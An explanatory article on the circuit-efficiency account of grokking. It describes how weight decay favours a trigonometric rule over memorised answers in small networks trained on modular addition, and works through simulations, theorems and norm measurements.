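# Circuit efficiency as an explanation of grokking

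## Grokking, weight decay and the two ways to fit a training set

Grokking is a delay between when some neural networks fit their training data and when they generalize. The network gets nearly all of its training examples right early on but still fails on examples outside the training set. Much later, with no change in the data or the settings, its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%. This is odd because, in the meantime, training has only adjusted the network on examples it already answers correctly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such a network can fit its training data either by storing the answers or by computing them from the rule behind the data, and that computing them requires smaller weights to produce equally confident answers, which weight decay favors.

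### Modular addition and what Power and colleagues saw

Most experiments on grokking use modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 11 + 2 = 1. With the modulus p = 113, the clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The experimenter picks some of them at random as training examples and keeps the rest as test examples, which the network never trains on. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 8 comes after 7. The task is small enough to test a network on every sum it has not seen. Researchers have used it so often that PAIR, a research group at Google, compares it to the fruit fly in biology.

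A team at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). A team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network meanwhile became accurate on data it had never seen. The team took the name from a word that the novelist Robert A. Heinlein coined for very thorough understanding. In the opening example of *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was trained on division modulo 97, with half of all equations in the training set. It had about 400,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, also called weights). Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely changed for the first 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly 1,000,000.

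Other operations showed the same delay, typically when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize in the training steps allowed. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together. With less, generalization took much longer. When the network learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, each 1% decrease in training data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. On some tasks the network never generalized. For example, it only memorized the training set for one cubic polynomial, even when given 95% of the table.

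Power and colleagues also tried a range of changes to the training procedure. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the other changes. But the million-step run above used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking.

The most important set-up for the efficiency account comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They used weight decay to train a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the possible sums (about 3,830) as training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then rose to nearly 100%. Varma's team later used almost the same network and settings.

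### Why the loss still falls when every answer is right

For each sum, the network produces 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total of the results turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and training lowers the average loss over the training set. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, while the loss depends on how far the right answer's logit is above the others.

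Suppose a network choosing among three answers gives the right one a logit of 2 and each wrong one a logit of 0. The right answer then has a probability of e²/(e² + 2), or 79%, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.24. The network is already correct, but doubling the logits raises the probability to 96% and lowers the loss to 0.036, and doubling them again brings the loss below 0.001. The loss never reaches zero, which is why Nanda and colleagues object to the common summary that a grokking network keeps learning after it has reached zero loss. Varma and colleagues prove more generally that once a network is right on every training example, multiplying all its logits by any constant above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss.

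The usual way to get larger logits is through larger parameters, and these have a price under weight decay. The parameter norm is the length of the vector of all the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. In the form that Varma's team uses, training minimizes

total loss = cross-entropy + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

where the constant α sets the strength of the decay. Suppose that in the three-answer network the logit of the right answer is always twice the norm, and that α is 0.01.

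| Parameter norm | Logit of the right answer | Its probability | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 79% | 0.240 | 0.005 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 4 | 96% | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.081 |

The network gives the right answer in every row. The cross-entropy falls from each row to the next, but the total loss is lowest, at about 0.045, near a norm of 2.5. Training settles at this minimum because beyond it the penalty grows faster than the cross-entropy shrinks.

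The network could also have a second mechanism that is just as accurate on the training examples but needs twice the norm to produce the same logits. Its penalty is four times as large for any given logit, and the lowest total loss it can reach on its own is about 0.116. A network that relies on this mechanism has perfect training accuracy, but it can still cut its total loss by more than half by switching to the first mechanism. Its training accuracy would stay the same throughout the switch.

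### Storing the answers, or adding angles

The simplest evidence that a network can store answers comes from random labels. If the experimenter assigns every training sum an arbitrary answer between 0 and 112, there is no rule to find, so a network that fits the data must have memorized it. Networks do this easily, and Varma's team uses random labels to train networks that only memorize. Varma and colleagues write that they do not understand the memorization algorithm, though they know of at least two versions, one that links a + b to b + a and one that treats the two as unrelated. In either version, the stored answers don't help with a new sum, and each example added to the training set is another answer to store.

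The other way is a trigonometric rule, which Nanda's team recovered from the weights of its trained network. The network places each number on a circle, as an angle, and adds the angles, so that the wrap-around at 113 comes for free. It does this on a few circles at once, with a different frequency on each, and the logit it gives to a candidate answer c is approximately

logit of c = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

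where the sum runs over a handful of whole numbers k. When c is the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong c at least some of the cosines are well below 1. One frequency alone would hardly do: with k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. Nanda's main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and with equal weights on the five the right answer scores 5 while its neighbor scores about −2. Such a sum accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies the loss rose sharply, and when they deleted everything except the five it fell by 70%.

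The rule works for all 12,769 sums, including those outside the training set. But a network can generalize without using it in this form. A team at MIT found networks that add the two points on the circle as arrows instead of adding their angles, and according to Quanta Magazine, only about 40% of the solutions in that team's networks were recognizable as either version. Nanda's team found some variant of the cosine sum in all of its networks that were trained with weight decay and generalized. Equating "the solution that generalizes" with the cosine sum therefore seems safe in this set-up, but less safe elsewhere.

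### The claim and its three ingredients

Varma's team calls any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits a circuit. A generalizing circuit implements the rule, and a memorizing circuit stores the training answers. The theory treats the two as independent, each with its own parameter norm, and they interact only in that their logits are added together. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Varma called this independence "completely unrealistic" and said that the two circuits certainly do not occupy separate sets of weights, since much of a network's norm sits in the same weights when it memorizes and when it later generalizes. Each term also covers many circuits, because different choices of frequency give different versions of the same rule, possibly with different parameter norms.

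A circuit is efficient if it needs little parameter norm to produce logits of a given size. The account says that grokking follows when three conditions hold together:

1. There is a generalizing circuit that does well on the training set, alongside a memorizing circuit that does well there and badly on unseen inputs.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

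The memorizing circuit forms first and brings training accuracy to 100%. Test accuracy stays poor because this circuit gives confident wrong answers on unseen sums. The loss is still above zero and the weight norm is high, so training can lower the sum of loss and weight penalty by strengthening the generalizing circuit and letting the memorizing one shrink. Whether the memorizing circuit vanishes or only becomes small depends on how steeply logits grow with the weights. Test accuracy rises only when the generalizing circuit's logits for the correct answers exceed the memorizing circuit's logits for the wrong ones, so a gradual shift between the circuits can appear as a sudden jump in test accuracy.

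Nanda's measurements fit this sequence well. The team removed the five key frequencies from the network's logits at each point in training and computed the training loss, to see how much the network relied on the rule. This loss rose from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, so the network was coming to depend on the rule even for its training examples. The sum of squared weights fell over the same period. Test loss stayed flat during that time and dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorized solution faded. These results are good evidence for the first and third conditions in this one task. They only suggest the second, because although the weight norm fell as the network came to depend on the rule, nobody had yet measured the norm each circuit requires by itself.

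The third condition is the one the theory assumes without deriving. Varma's best guess, given on AXRP, is that memorization can proceed piece by piece because each stored answer lowers the loss by itself, while the rule has several parts that are of little use until the others are in place. Something must also start the rule off, and he finds it most plausible that a randomly initialized network already contains faint versions of it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proved something close to this for two-layer networks. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate. That paper too describes grokking as memorization followed by a period in which weight decay removes what the rule does not need. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) still treats it as an open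 question why training on these data should lead to cosines at all, since being able to represent a rule does not guarantee that a network will learn it.

### Where the idea came from

Most of this reasoning was in print before Varma's paper. In an appendix labeled as speculation, Nanda and colleagues argued that the complexity of a memorized solution grows with the training set while that of the rule stays constant, so "the two must cross at some point". This crossing point became the critical dataset size in Varma's paper. They also saw that calling the rule simpler is not enough, because a network under weight decay always trades larger logits against smaller weights, so the two solutions have to be compared at equal loss. The key, they wrote, is that "generalization will have smaller weights *holding train loss fixed*", which is very nearly the definition of efficiency.

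Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) reached the same three conditions in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, while looking for a single explanation of grokking and double descent, a pattern in which test performance improves, worsens and then improves again as a model grows or trains for longer. They model a network as a collection of patterns, each of which comes to classify more of the training data along an S-shaped curve at its own speed. Grokking occurs when a slow pattern that generalizes well comes after a fast one that generalizes badly, and when the "inductive biases" of training, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, eventually favor the slow one. The model reproduces the grokking curve, but Davies and colleagues add the preference by hand, by giving one pattern extra weight. They only guess at its source, suggesting that weight decay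 hinders solutions based on memorization.

Varma and colleagues name this as the work closest to their own. They add a measurable definition of the bias, the parameter norm that a circuit needs to produce a given logit. An unspecified preference for the slow pattern fits almost any training curve in which generalization comes late, but a measured difference in norm could have the wrong sign. The difference should also change predictably when the experimenter adds or removes training examples.

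## A simulation with two lookup tables

The efficiency account could fail because the three conditions are not enough to produce grokking, or because real networks do not meet them. Varma and colleagues tested only the first possibility, in a simulation with no neural network. They replaced each circuit with a fixed table of answers and used gradient descent to set how heavily to rely on each table. Gradient descent is the usual training method, which changes parameters step by step to lower the loss. They do not intend the simulation to predict how any real network trains.

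### Two fixed tables and four trained numbers

As in addition modulo 113, there are 113 possible answers. For every training example, both tables have a 1 beside the right answer and a 0 beside the other 112. They differ only on test examples, where the generalizing table still has its 1 beside the right answer but the memorizing table has it beside a wrong one. Each table also has an adjustable weight, w_G for the generalizing table and w_M for the memorizing table, and the logit of an answer y is

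logit of y = w_G × (generalizing table's entry for y) + w_M × (memorizing table's entry for y)

On a training example the right answer therefore has a logit of w_G + w_M and every other answer has 0. On a test example the right answer has only w_G, and one wrong answer has w_M. The two cross-entropy losses follow directly:

training cross-entropy = −ln [ e^(w_G + w_M) / (112 + e^(w_G + w_M)) ]

test cross-entropy = −ln [ e^(w_G) / (111 + e^(w_G) + e^(w_M)) ]

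Both weights start at zero, so all answers are equally likely and both losses equal ln 113, or 4.73. Increasing either weight lowers the training loss. The test answers are right only when w_G is larger than w_M.

Varma's team made each weight the product of two subweights (w_G = w_G1 × w_G2, and likewise for w_M) and trained the subweights, because training the two weights directly would give no control over how fast each one grows. The slope of the loss with respect to w_G1 is w_G2 times its slope with respect to w_G, so w_G1 grows very slowly when w_G2 is tiny. In the main run, the first subweight of each table starts at 0. The second starts at 1 for the memorizing table and at 0.005 for the generalizing table. After one training step at the learning rate of 0.01, w_M is about 0.01 and w_G is 40,000 times smaller.

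A table has no parameters, so Varma's team had to model its norm. They took the formula from a simple network made of layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, with no added constants. If such a network has κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. Conversely, multiplying the logits by w takes parameters that are w^(1/κ) times as large. If a circuit has norm P at a weight of 1, then at a weight of w

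modeled norm = w^(1/κ) × P

Here κ is the scaling exponent, and P serves as the measure of efficiency: the lower P is, the more efficient the circuit. The ratio of logits to norm might seem a more natural measure, but it changes as the circuit grows, while P belongs to the circuit at any size. All the runs use κ = 1.2. Doubling a table's logits then multiplies its norm by 1.78 and its squared norm by 3.17. Training minimizes

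total loss = training cross-entropy + (α/2) × [ w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M² ]

with α = 0.005. (The paper's description of the runs prints the penalty without α or the ½, although it lists α among the settings. Dropping only the ½ would change the final weights worked out below by less than a tenth.)

### Three runs

| P_G | P_M | Starting subweight, generalizing | Starting subweight, memorizing | Result |
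|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Grokking |
| 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | No generalization |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Generalization without delay |

With a generalizing table that is more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation reproduces the familiar grokking curves. The memorizing weight grows immediately and the training loss drops. According to the formulas above, the memorizing table alone would settle at a weight of about 7.4, with a training cross-entropy of 0.07 and a test cross-entropy of 7.5, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. The generalizing weight starts to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then replaces most of the memorizing weight, and both the test loss and the total norm fall. The total loss is lowest with w_G near 7.8 and w_M near 1.0. At that point the test cross-entropy is 0.04 and the norm is 5.9, compared with 10.6 for the memorizing table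 alone.

The small starting subweight only partly explains the delay. The fast memorizing table also weakens the cross-entropy gradient on w_G, the slow table's weight. This gradient is proportional to the probability still on wrong answers, which falls from 99% at the start to about 6% once the memorizing table has settled, so the gradient shrinks to about a sixteenth of its initial size. It doesn't vanish, because weight decay stops the memorizing weight's growth before the cross-entropy gets close to zero.

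When Varma's team raised the cost of the generalizing table from 1 to 4, the test loss stayed high throughout. They write that the generalizing weight never grows. But by their theorem, discussed next, the loss is lowest when the generalizing weight is one eighth of the memorizing weight, so it should grow slightly given enough steps. That growth would be far too small to change any answer, and the test cross-entropy would still be about 6.

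The third run gives both tables the same start. The cross-entropy pushes both weights up equally, but at equal weights the penalty pushes the memorizing table's weight down four times as hard. The generalizing table is therefore ahead from the beginning, and test loss falls along with training loss. In this run, efficiency alone is enough to produce generalization but doesn't delay it.

These runs support the claim that the conditions are sufficient, and they show that efficiency and slowness are both necessary within this model. They are not evidence that a transformer meets the conditions. All test examples are alike in the simulation, so test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% in the step when w_G overtakes w_M, whereas real networks pass through intermediate values such as 50%. Varma told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the theory breaks down here because a real generalizing circuit is more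 confident on some inputs than on others, so it overtakes the memorizing circuit at different times on different inputs.

### One circuit takes everything, or each gets a share

Once the generalizing circuit has formed, does the memorizing one disappear? Varma and colleagues answer this for their model in a theorem (D.4 in the paper). It covers any number of circuits that give the same logits on the training set but have different values of P. At the weights that minimize the total loss:

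- if κ is at least 2, every circuit that costs more than the cheapest has a weight of zero;
- if κ is below 2, every circuit has some weight, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The proof rests on swapping weight between circuits. Because all the circuits agree on the training examples, the cross-entropy depends only on the sum of their weights. Moving some weight from one circuit to another leaves it unchanged, and the better division is simply the one with the smaller penalty. Suppose there are 9 units of weight to divide between a generalizing circuit with P = 1 and a memorizing circuit with P = 2. The sum of the squared norms is then:

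| Generalizing weight | Memorizing weight | Squared norm, κ = 1.2 | Squared norm, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 17.3 |

With κ = 3, each additional unit on a circuit adds less penalty than the one before, so using a second circuit adds unnecessary penalty. The proof starts with a supposedly best division that gives some weight to a less efficient circuit, then moves all of that weight to the most efficient one. This lowers the penalty, because (a + b)^r is never more than a^r + b^r when r is between 0 and 1, and here r is 2/κ. The original division therefore wasn't the best. At κ = 2, every unit on a given circuit adds the same penalty, and the most efficient circuit still gets all the weight.

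With κ = 1.2, the penalty on a circuit rises faster as its weight grows, and the first small amount of weight adds almost no penalty. Moving a little weight to a circuit that has none therefore always lowers the total penalty. Shifting weight stops helping when the derivative of the penalty, (α/κ) × P² × w^(2/κ − 1), is the same for every circuit. Solving for w under this condition gives the power of P in the theorem, which is −2.4/0.8 = −3 for κ = 1.2. A circuit with twice the P gets one eighth as much weight, as in the second row of the table.

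The less efficient circuit's share of the weight shrinks smoothly as κ approaches 2. A circuit that needs twice the parameter norm for the same output gets a quarter as much weight as the other at κ = 1, 1/64 as much at κ = 1.5 and less than 1/200,000 as much at κ = 1.8. The change at κ = 2 is much sharper when two circuits need the same norm, because they share the weight equally below 2 and one of them gets all of it above 2. Semi-grokking depends on this difference. Varma and colleagues also prove the theorem for penalties on other powers of the norm, where the threshold is that power instead of 2.

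It is harder to say which case applies to a real network. Taken literally, the formula for the norm puts any network with two or more layers of the simple kind in the first case, and no number of layers corresponds to κ = 1.2. Real circuits can also grow in ways other than scaling up all their parameters. Varma pointed out to Filan that, where the network has room, duplicating a circuit increases the squared norm less than scaling it up. Duplication doubles both the logits and the squared norm, whereas doubling the logits by scaling multiplies the squared norm by 3.17 when κ = 1.2. He also expects a memorizing circuit to turn into other memorizing circuits during training, rather than keep its form and shrink by a single scale factor.

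The formula matched the team's measurements poorly. Rohin Shah, replying to readers online on behalf of Varma and colleagues, wrote that they had initially guessed that norm and logits follow a power law in real networks, but that nearly everything they measured "seemed to falsify" it. He allowed that a confounding factor might have misled them, because they measured the logits for memorization in networks trained on random labels, which may differ from the memorizing circuit inside a network that groks. He added that their other attempts to make numerical predictions from the theory "fell pretty flat".

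This failure matters less than it might seem to, because the argument for grokking requires only that the more efficient circuit end up stronger, and it does in both cases of the theorem. The exact shares, however, depend on κ. The figure of an eighth comes from setting κ = 1.2, a value chosen for a demonstration.

### A gap that should not close

The second case of the theorem implies that if the exponent is small enough, some memorization should survive even when the training set is large and the network has grokked. The network should then do slightly better on its training data than on new data, permanently. This prediction is not in the paper. Varma told Filan about it months after publication, when he had recently thought of it. He said that this does happen, but gave no figures.

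The simulation shows how large such a gap might be. With the first run's settings, the cross-entropy at the lowest total loss is 0.017 on training examples and 0.044 on test examples. The two differ because the memorizing table adds its remaining weight to the right answer in training but to a wrong answer in testing. A larger training set should make memorizing less efficient. If the memorizing table is a quarter as efficient as the generalizing one, instead of half as efficient, its share falls to 1/64 and the cross-entropy is 0.018 in training and 0.020 in testing. The gap narrows as memorizing becomes less efficient but never closes. With κ at 2 or above there would be no gap, because the memorizing table would have no weight left.

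A small gap is weak evidence for the theory, since networks commonly do a little better on their training data for many reasons. Varma proposed a stricter test that measures each circuit's efficiency separately and uses the measurements to predict the gap at every training-set size. That test would need a working formula for how norm turns into logits, which the team's power law failed to provide.

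### Why the rule might be slower to learn

The theorem shows where total loss is lowest, but not how long gradient descent takes to get there or whether it gets there at all. Varma told Filan that the theory as a whole is mostly about the steady state in which training ends. The theory assumes that the generalizing circuit grows slowly, and the simulation includes this only as the number 0.005.

The explanation that Varma favors, that a rule has several parts which are useless without each other, comes from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, who proposed it in 2022 for losses that stay flat and then suddenly drop. The subweights come from them too. Suppose the loss pushes the weight of a circuit upward with a constant strength g. If the weight is a single parameter, it grows steadily, as g × t after a time t. If it is the product of two subweights that start at 0 and s, each one's growth depends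 on the size of the other, and the product is

w = ½ s² sinh(2gt)

where sinh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With s = 0.005, the product needs about six times as long as the single parameter to reach 1. Halfway through that time it is still only 0.0025. From outside, nothing seems to happen and then the circuit appears quickly, although the push has been the same throughout.

In the interview, Varma described memorization as a single parameter and the rule as the product of two. He reasoned that a randomly initialized network already has most of what memorization needs, so training only has to fill in the values. In the paper's simulation, however, both tables have two subweights, and only the starting values differ. The simulation therefore shows what happens when one circuit is slow, but it cannot show that having more parts makes it slow.

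The best experimental support comes from a study of a different mechanism. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines how small transformers learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what came after it. It extends the model of Jermyn and Shlegeris to a product of three parts. When all three parts are trained, the loss stays flat and then drops suddenly. Fixing one part at its final value speeds up learning but does not remove the sudden drop. A part improves smoothly from the start only when the other two are fixed.

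The same intervention on an actual two-layer transformer gave similar results. The full network's loss took about 200,000 training iterations to drop. When the experimenters supplied a finished first layer, which attends to the previous symbol and passes it on, the drop took about 75,000. When they supplied everything except the copying step, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau.

This is causal evidence that interdependent parts can turn smooth learning into a long wait followed by a sudden drop. However, the experiment has no competing memorizing circuit, and its task is not arithmetic. To run the matching experiment for grokking, one could give a network some finished parts of the trigonometric rule, such as the placement of the numbers on circles, and check whether the other parts then form as fast as memorization does.

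Circuits that share parts can also affect each other's speed in ways the simulation cannot reproduce, because each lookup table can only slow the other down by reducing the remaining error. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) models two mechanisms that share two of their three parts and compete over the third. There too the faster mechanism forms first and later gives way to the slower one, which the loss favors in the long run. The difference in speed is again set by hand, by making the slower mechanism's own part eight times as large. But in the transformer that this model is based on, sharing also helped. On data that only the fast strategy could solve, the network was stuck on a plateau, but it learned quickly once the experimenters gave it second-layer weights from a network that had ended up with the slower strategy. If memorizing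 and generalizing circuits overlap in a similar way, memorization might even help the network learn the rule. Experiments with wrong labels can help to settle whether they do overlap.

Some explanations of the delay do not depend on how many parts the rule has. For modular addition, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the "kernel regime" in *Why Do You Grok?*. This is an early phase in which the weights have moved so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. They prove that in this phase no model that treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols can generalize well unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all possible sums. On this view, the network learns the rule late because it cannot do so from a small sample until it leaves the kernel regime.

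*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that, in modular addition and multiplication, the delay grows linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the norm at memorization and the norm after generalization. On sparse parity, where the network must tell whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions is odd or even, the final norm was 1.6 to 2.0 times the norm at memorization, and there was no delay. That fits the efficiency account well, since the account gives no reason for a network to move from a memorized solution to one with a larger norm. But a difference in norm cannot produce a delay by itself. In the third run of the simulation, both tables are as efficient as in the first, but the simulation generalizes immediately because the memorizing table has no head start. The delay law applies only if the network reaches a memorized solution first. That depends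 on how fast the network memorizes relative to how fast it generalizes, which *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures in networks of different sizes.

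## Measuring what each circuit costs as the training set grows

Varma and colleagues set each circuit's efficiency by hand in the simulation with lookup tables. For real networks, they argue that the number of training examples determines which circuit is more efficient. They tested this by measuring parameter norms.

### One more training example

A network needs some minimum parameter norm to give the right answer a fixed logit on every training example. Adding an example cannot lower this minimum, because any network that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one. Varma and colleagues make this argument in terms of trained networks. If the network trained on the larger set were more efficient, it would also do better on the smaller set, with a similar cross-entropy and a lower weight penalty, so training on the smaller set should already have found it.

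If a network already gives the right answer to a new training example, it fits the larger set without any change, and the weight norm it needs stays the same. If it gives a wrong answer, its weights have to change, which usually requires a larger norm. A network that computes the rule gets every new sum right, so the norm it needs should stay constant as the training set grows. A network that memorizes answers gets a new sum right only by luck, or if it has stored the same two numbers in the opposite order and treats a + b and b + a alike, so the norm it needs should rise with nearly every example.

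A handful of examples is easy to memorize, so Varma's team assumes that memorizing is more efficient than using the rule for tiny training sets, such as those with fewer than five examples. If memorizing becomes less efficient than using the rule as the training set grows, the two are equally efficient at some size in between, called the critical dataset size, D_crit. The theory predicts grokking well above D_crit and continued memorization well below it.

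In this invented example, the rule has a norm of 10 at any dataset size, and memorizing D examples takes a norm of 0.25 × √D. The squared norm for memorizing is therefore D/16, so each memorized example adds 1/16. The rule's squared norm is 100, which equals that of 1,600 memorized examples, so the critical dataset size is 1,600. The last column below applies the theorem from the simulation, with κ = 1.2.

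| Training examples | Cost of the rule | Cost of memorizing | Weight on the rule ÷ weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 1/64 |
| 400 | 10 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 1,600 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3,600 | 10 | 15 | 3.4 |
| 6,400 | 10 | 20 | 8 |

Some tasks may have no such crossing. With a modulus of 31, there are only 961 possible sums. Memorizing all of them would cost 7.75 in this example, which is less than the cost of the rule if that stayed at 10. Varma and colleagues give the same caveat for any task with few possible inputs.

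The same contrast appears in a simpler kind of model that mathematicians can analyze. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) studies how large a norm networks need to fit their training data exactly when training adjusts only the last layer. A finite norm is enough for any number of examples if the labels contain no noise, but the required norm grows in proportion to the number of examples if the labels contain random noise, which a model can only memorize.

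### Networks with only one circuit

Dividing one network's norm between two circuits is hard, so Varma and colleagues trained networks that should each contain only one circuit. The task was addition modulo 113. To get memorizing networks, they gave the training sums completely random answers, and they took the entire norm at the end of training as the norm needed to memorize. To get generalizing networks, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the norm of the logits came from the cosines of the trigonometric rule.

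The researchers varied the number of training examples, the random seed and the strength of weight decay, which changes the final parameter norm. For each run, they recorded the logit of the correct answer, the parameter norm and the size of the training set.

Raw norms would be a poor basis for comparison. As Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues explained in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), cross-entropy always pushes the logits up, so without weight decay the final norm mostly reflects how long training ran. Varma's team therefore sorted the runs into six groups by the size of the correct logit and, for each group, plotted the norm against the number of training examples. Each curve shows how much norm a circuit needs to produce roughly the same logit.

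Memorizing networks need a larger parameter norm to produce a given logit as the training set grows, while the norm for generalizing networks stays flat. Memorizing networks also have a much wider range of norms, and at the extremes some are more efficient than the generalizing ones. In written answers to the company Arize AI, Shah, one of the paper's authors, said that generalizing networks usually had norms of roughly 27 to 33 and that memorizing networks reached such norms with roughly 500 to 1,000 examples. The team used this comparison to estimate the critical size.

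The result for memorizing is more secure than the result for generalizing, because the flat curves come only from networks with large training sets. Comparing the two circuits at 500 to 1,000 examples therefore assumes that the generalizing circuit needs the same parameter norm there as it does with many more examples. The argument about adding one more example gives a reason to expect this, but the experiment did not measure it.

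Random labels may also make memorizing real sums look less efficient than it is. In the real data, a + b and b + a have the same answer, which a network could store once, but random labels give the two orders unrelated answers. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) avoids this in its memorization runs by giving both orders the same random label. The difference should be small near the critical size, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 12,769 sums contains both orders of only 39 pairs on average. A training set of 3,830 sums, as in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, contains both orders of about 570 pairs.

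Neyshabur and colleagues had earlier trained an image-recognition network on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled pictures, with either the true labels or random ones. They measured the norm relative to the lead of the correct logit over the best wrong one. They expected this measure to grow almost linearly with the number of examples for random labels, and only a little for true labels. With all four kinds of norm they tried, the measure was higher for random labels at every training set size they tested, so the curves do not cross, and the gap widened as the set grew. The idea that memorizing more data requires a larger norm relative to this lead is therefore older than this explanation of grokking, and it holds outside arithmetic. Varma's team added the crossing and the claim that grokking depends on it.

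A more recent experiment gives some indirect support for the claim that the parameter norm needed to implement the rule does not depend on the size of the training set. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 59 and recorded its norm when test accuracy first reached 90%. The norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as they varied the training set from 30% to 65% of all sums, or about 1,040 to 2,260 examples. It did depend on weight decay, rising from 49 to 63 when they made the decay ten times weaker. However, they recorded the norm in the middle of the transition, when some memorization may remain, and did not compare networks at equal logits.

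### Large differences between random seeds

The measurements by Varma and colleagues vary a lot with the random seed. In the scatter plot of all their generalizing networks, a larger norm does not seem to go with larger logits, which seems to contradict the theory. The team calls this a statistical artifact of the seeds.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could arise. Suppose one seed leads to an efficient version of the rule, with a logit of 20 at a norm of 28 and 24 at a norm of 30. Another seed leads to a less efficient version, with a logit of 18 at a norm of 32 and 22 at a norm of 34. For each seed, a larger norm gives a larger logit, but the correlation across all four networks is exactly zero. In the real plot, runs that share a seed and a training-set size but differ in weight decay form stripes that go up and to the right, as the theory predicts.

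Varma's team speculates that efficiency varies so much between seeds because the initial weights determine which of the many possible circuits training finds. This surprised Filan, who thought there could not be that many ways to add two numbers modulo 113 and would have expected gradient descent to find the most efficient one. Varma replied that versions of the trigonometric rule differ in how many frequencies they use and how strong each one is. He added that networks with different seeds often differ in test performance in other areas of deep learning too, so it is not clear that gradient descent can reach the best solution from every starting point.

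Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) observed this kind of variety directly in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained small networks to combine the elements of various groups, which are mathematical systems such as clock arithmetic and the ways of shuffling five objects. The networks consistently learned one general algorithm, of which the trigonometric rule is a special case. But which components they used (the frequencies, in the case of addition), and how many, differed from seed to seed. It is still unclear whether such choices account for the differences in norm, a question Varma raised for future work.

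Because of this variation, the experiment tests the one-more-example argument less directly. The argument is about the most efficient possible circuit, whereas the experiment measures whichever circuits training found. Each run also has its own critical dataset size, because the efficiency of both circuits depends on the seed.

### Splitting a network's logits in two

The 95% check uses a method that Varma and colleagues took from Chughtai and colleagues. The trigonometric rule predicts a pattern for the logits on every possible input, so it is possible to calculate how much of that pattern a network's logits contain:

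1. Run the network on all 12,769 sums and put the 113 logits for each sum into one long vector of 113³ = 1,442,897 numbers.
2. For each frequency k from 1 to 56, make a vector of the same length from the values of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). Frequencies above 56 only repeat these vectors.
3. Project the network's vector onto each of the 56 cosine vectors and add up the results. The sum is the trigonometric part of the logits.
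4. Subtract this part from the network's vector. The remainder counts as memorization.

The 56 vectors are all at right angles to one another, so no part of the logits is counted twice. A vector of random numbers would have less than 1% of its length in the space they span, so 95% is a demanding standard. It still leaves some room for memorization. Perpendicular lengths add as squares, so when the trigonometric part has 95% of the total length, the remainder can have 31%. The method also worked well for Chughtai's team on permutations of five objects, where two directions accounted for 84.8% of the variance in one network's logits and using only those two lowered the test loss by 70%.

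The remainder is a cruder measure. The memorization algorithm is unknown, so Varma and colleagues cannot project onto it and instead count everything that is not a cosine as memorized. They note that both circuits give the right answer a high logit on the training examples, so the projection also captures some of the memorizing circuit's contribution and tends to overstate the generalizing circuit and understate the memorizing one. In some networks the memorizing circuit appears to give correct training answers large negative logits, which the team thinks is probably due to this error. Another flaw they list is that their measure uses only the size of the correct logit, while the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others.

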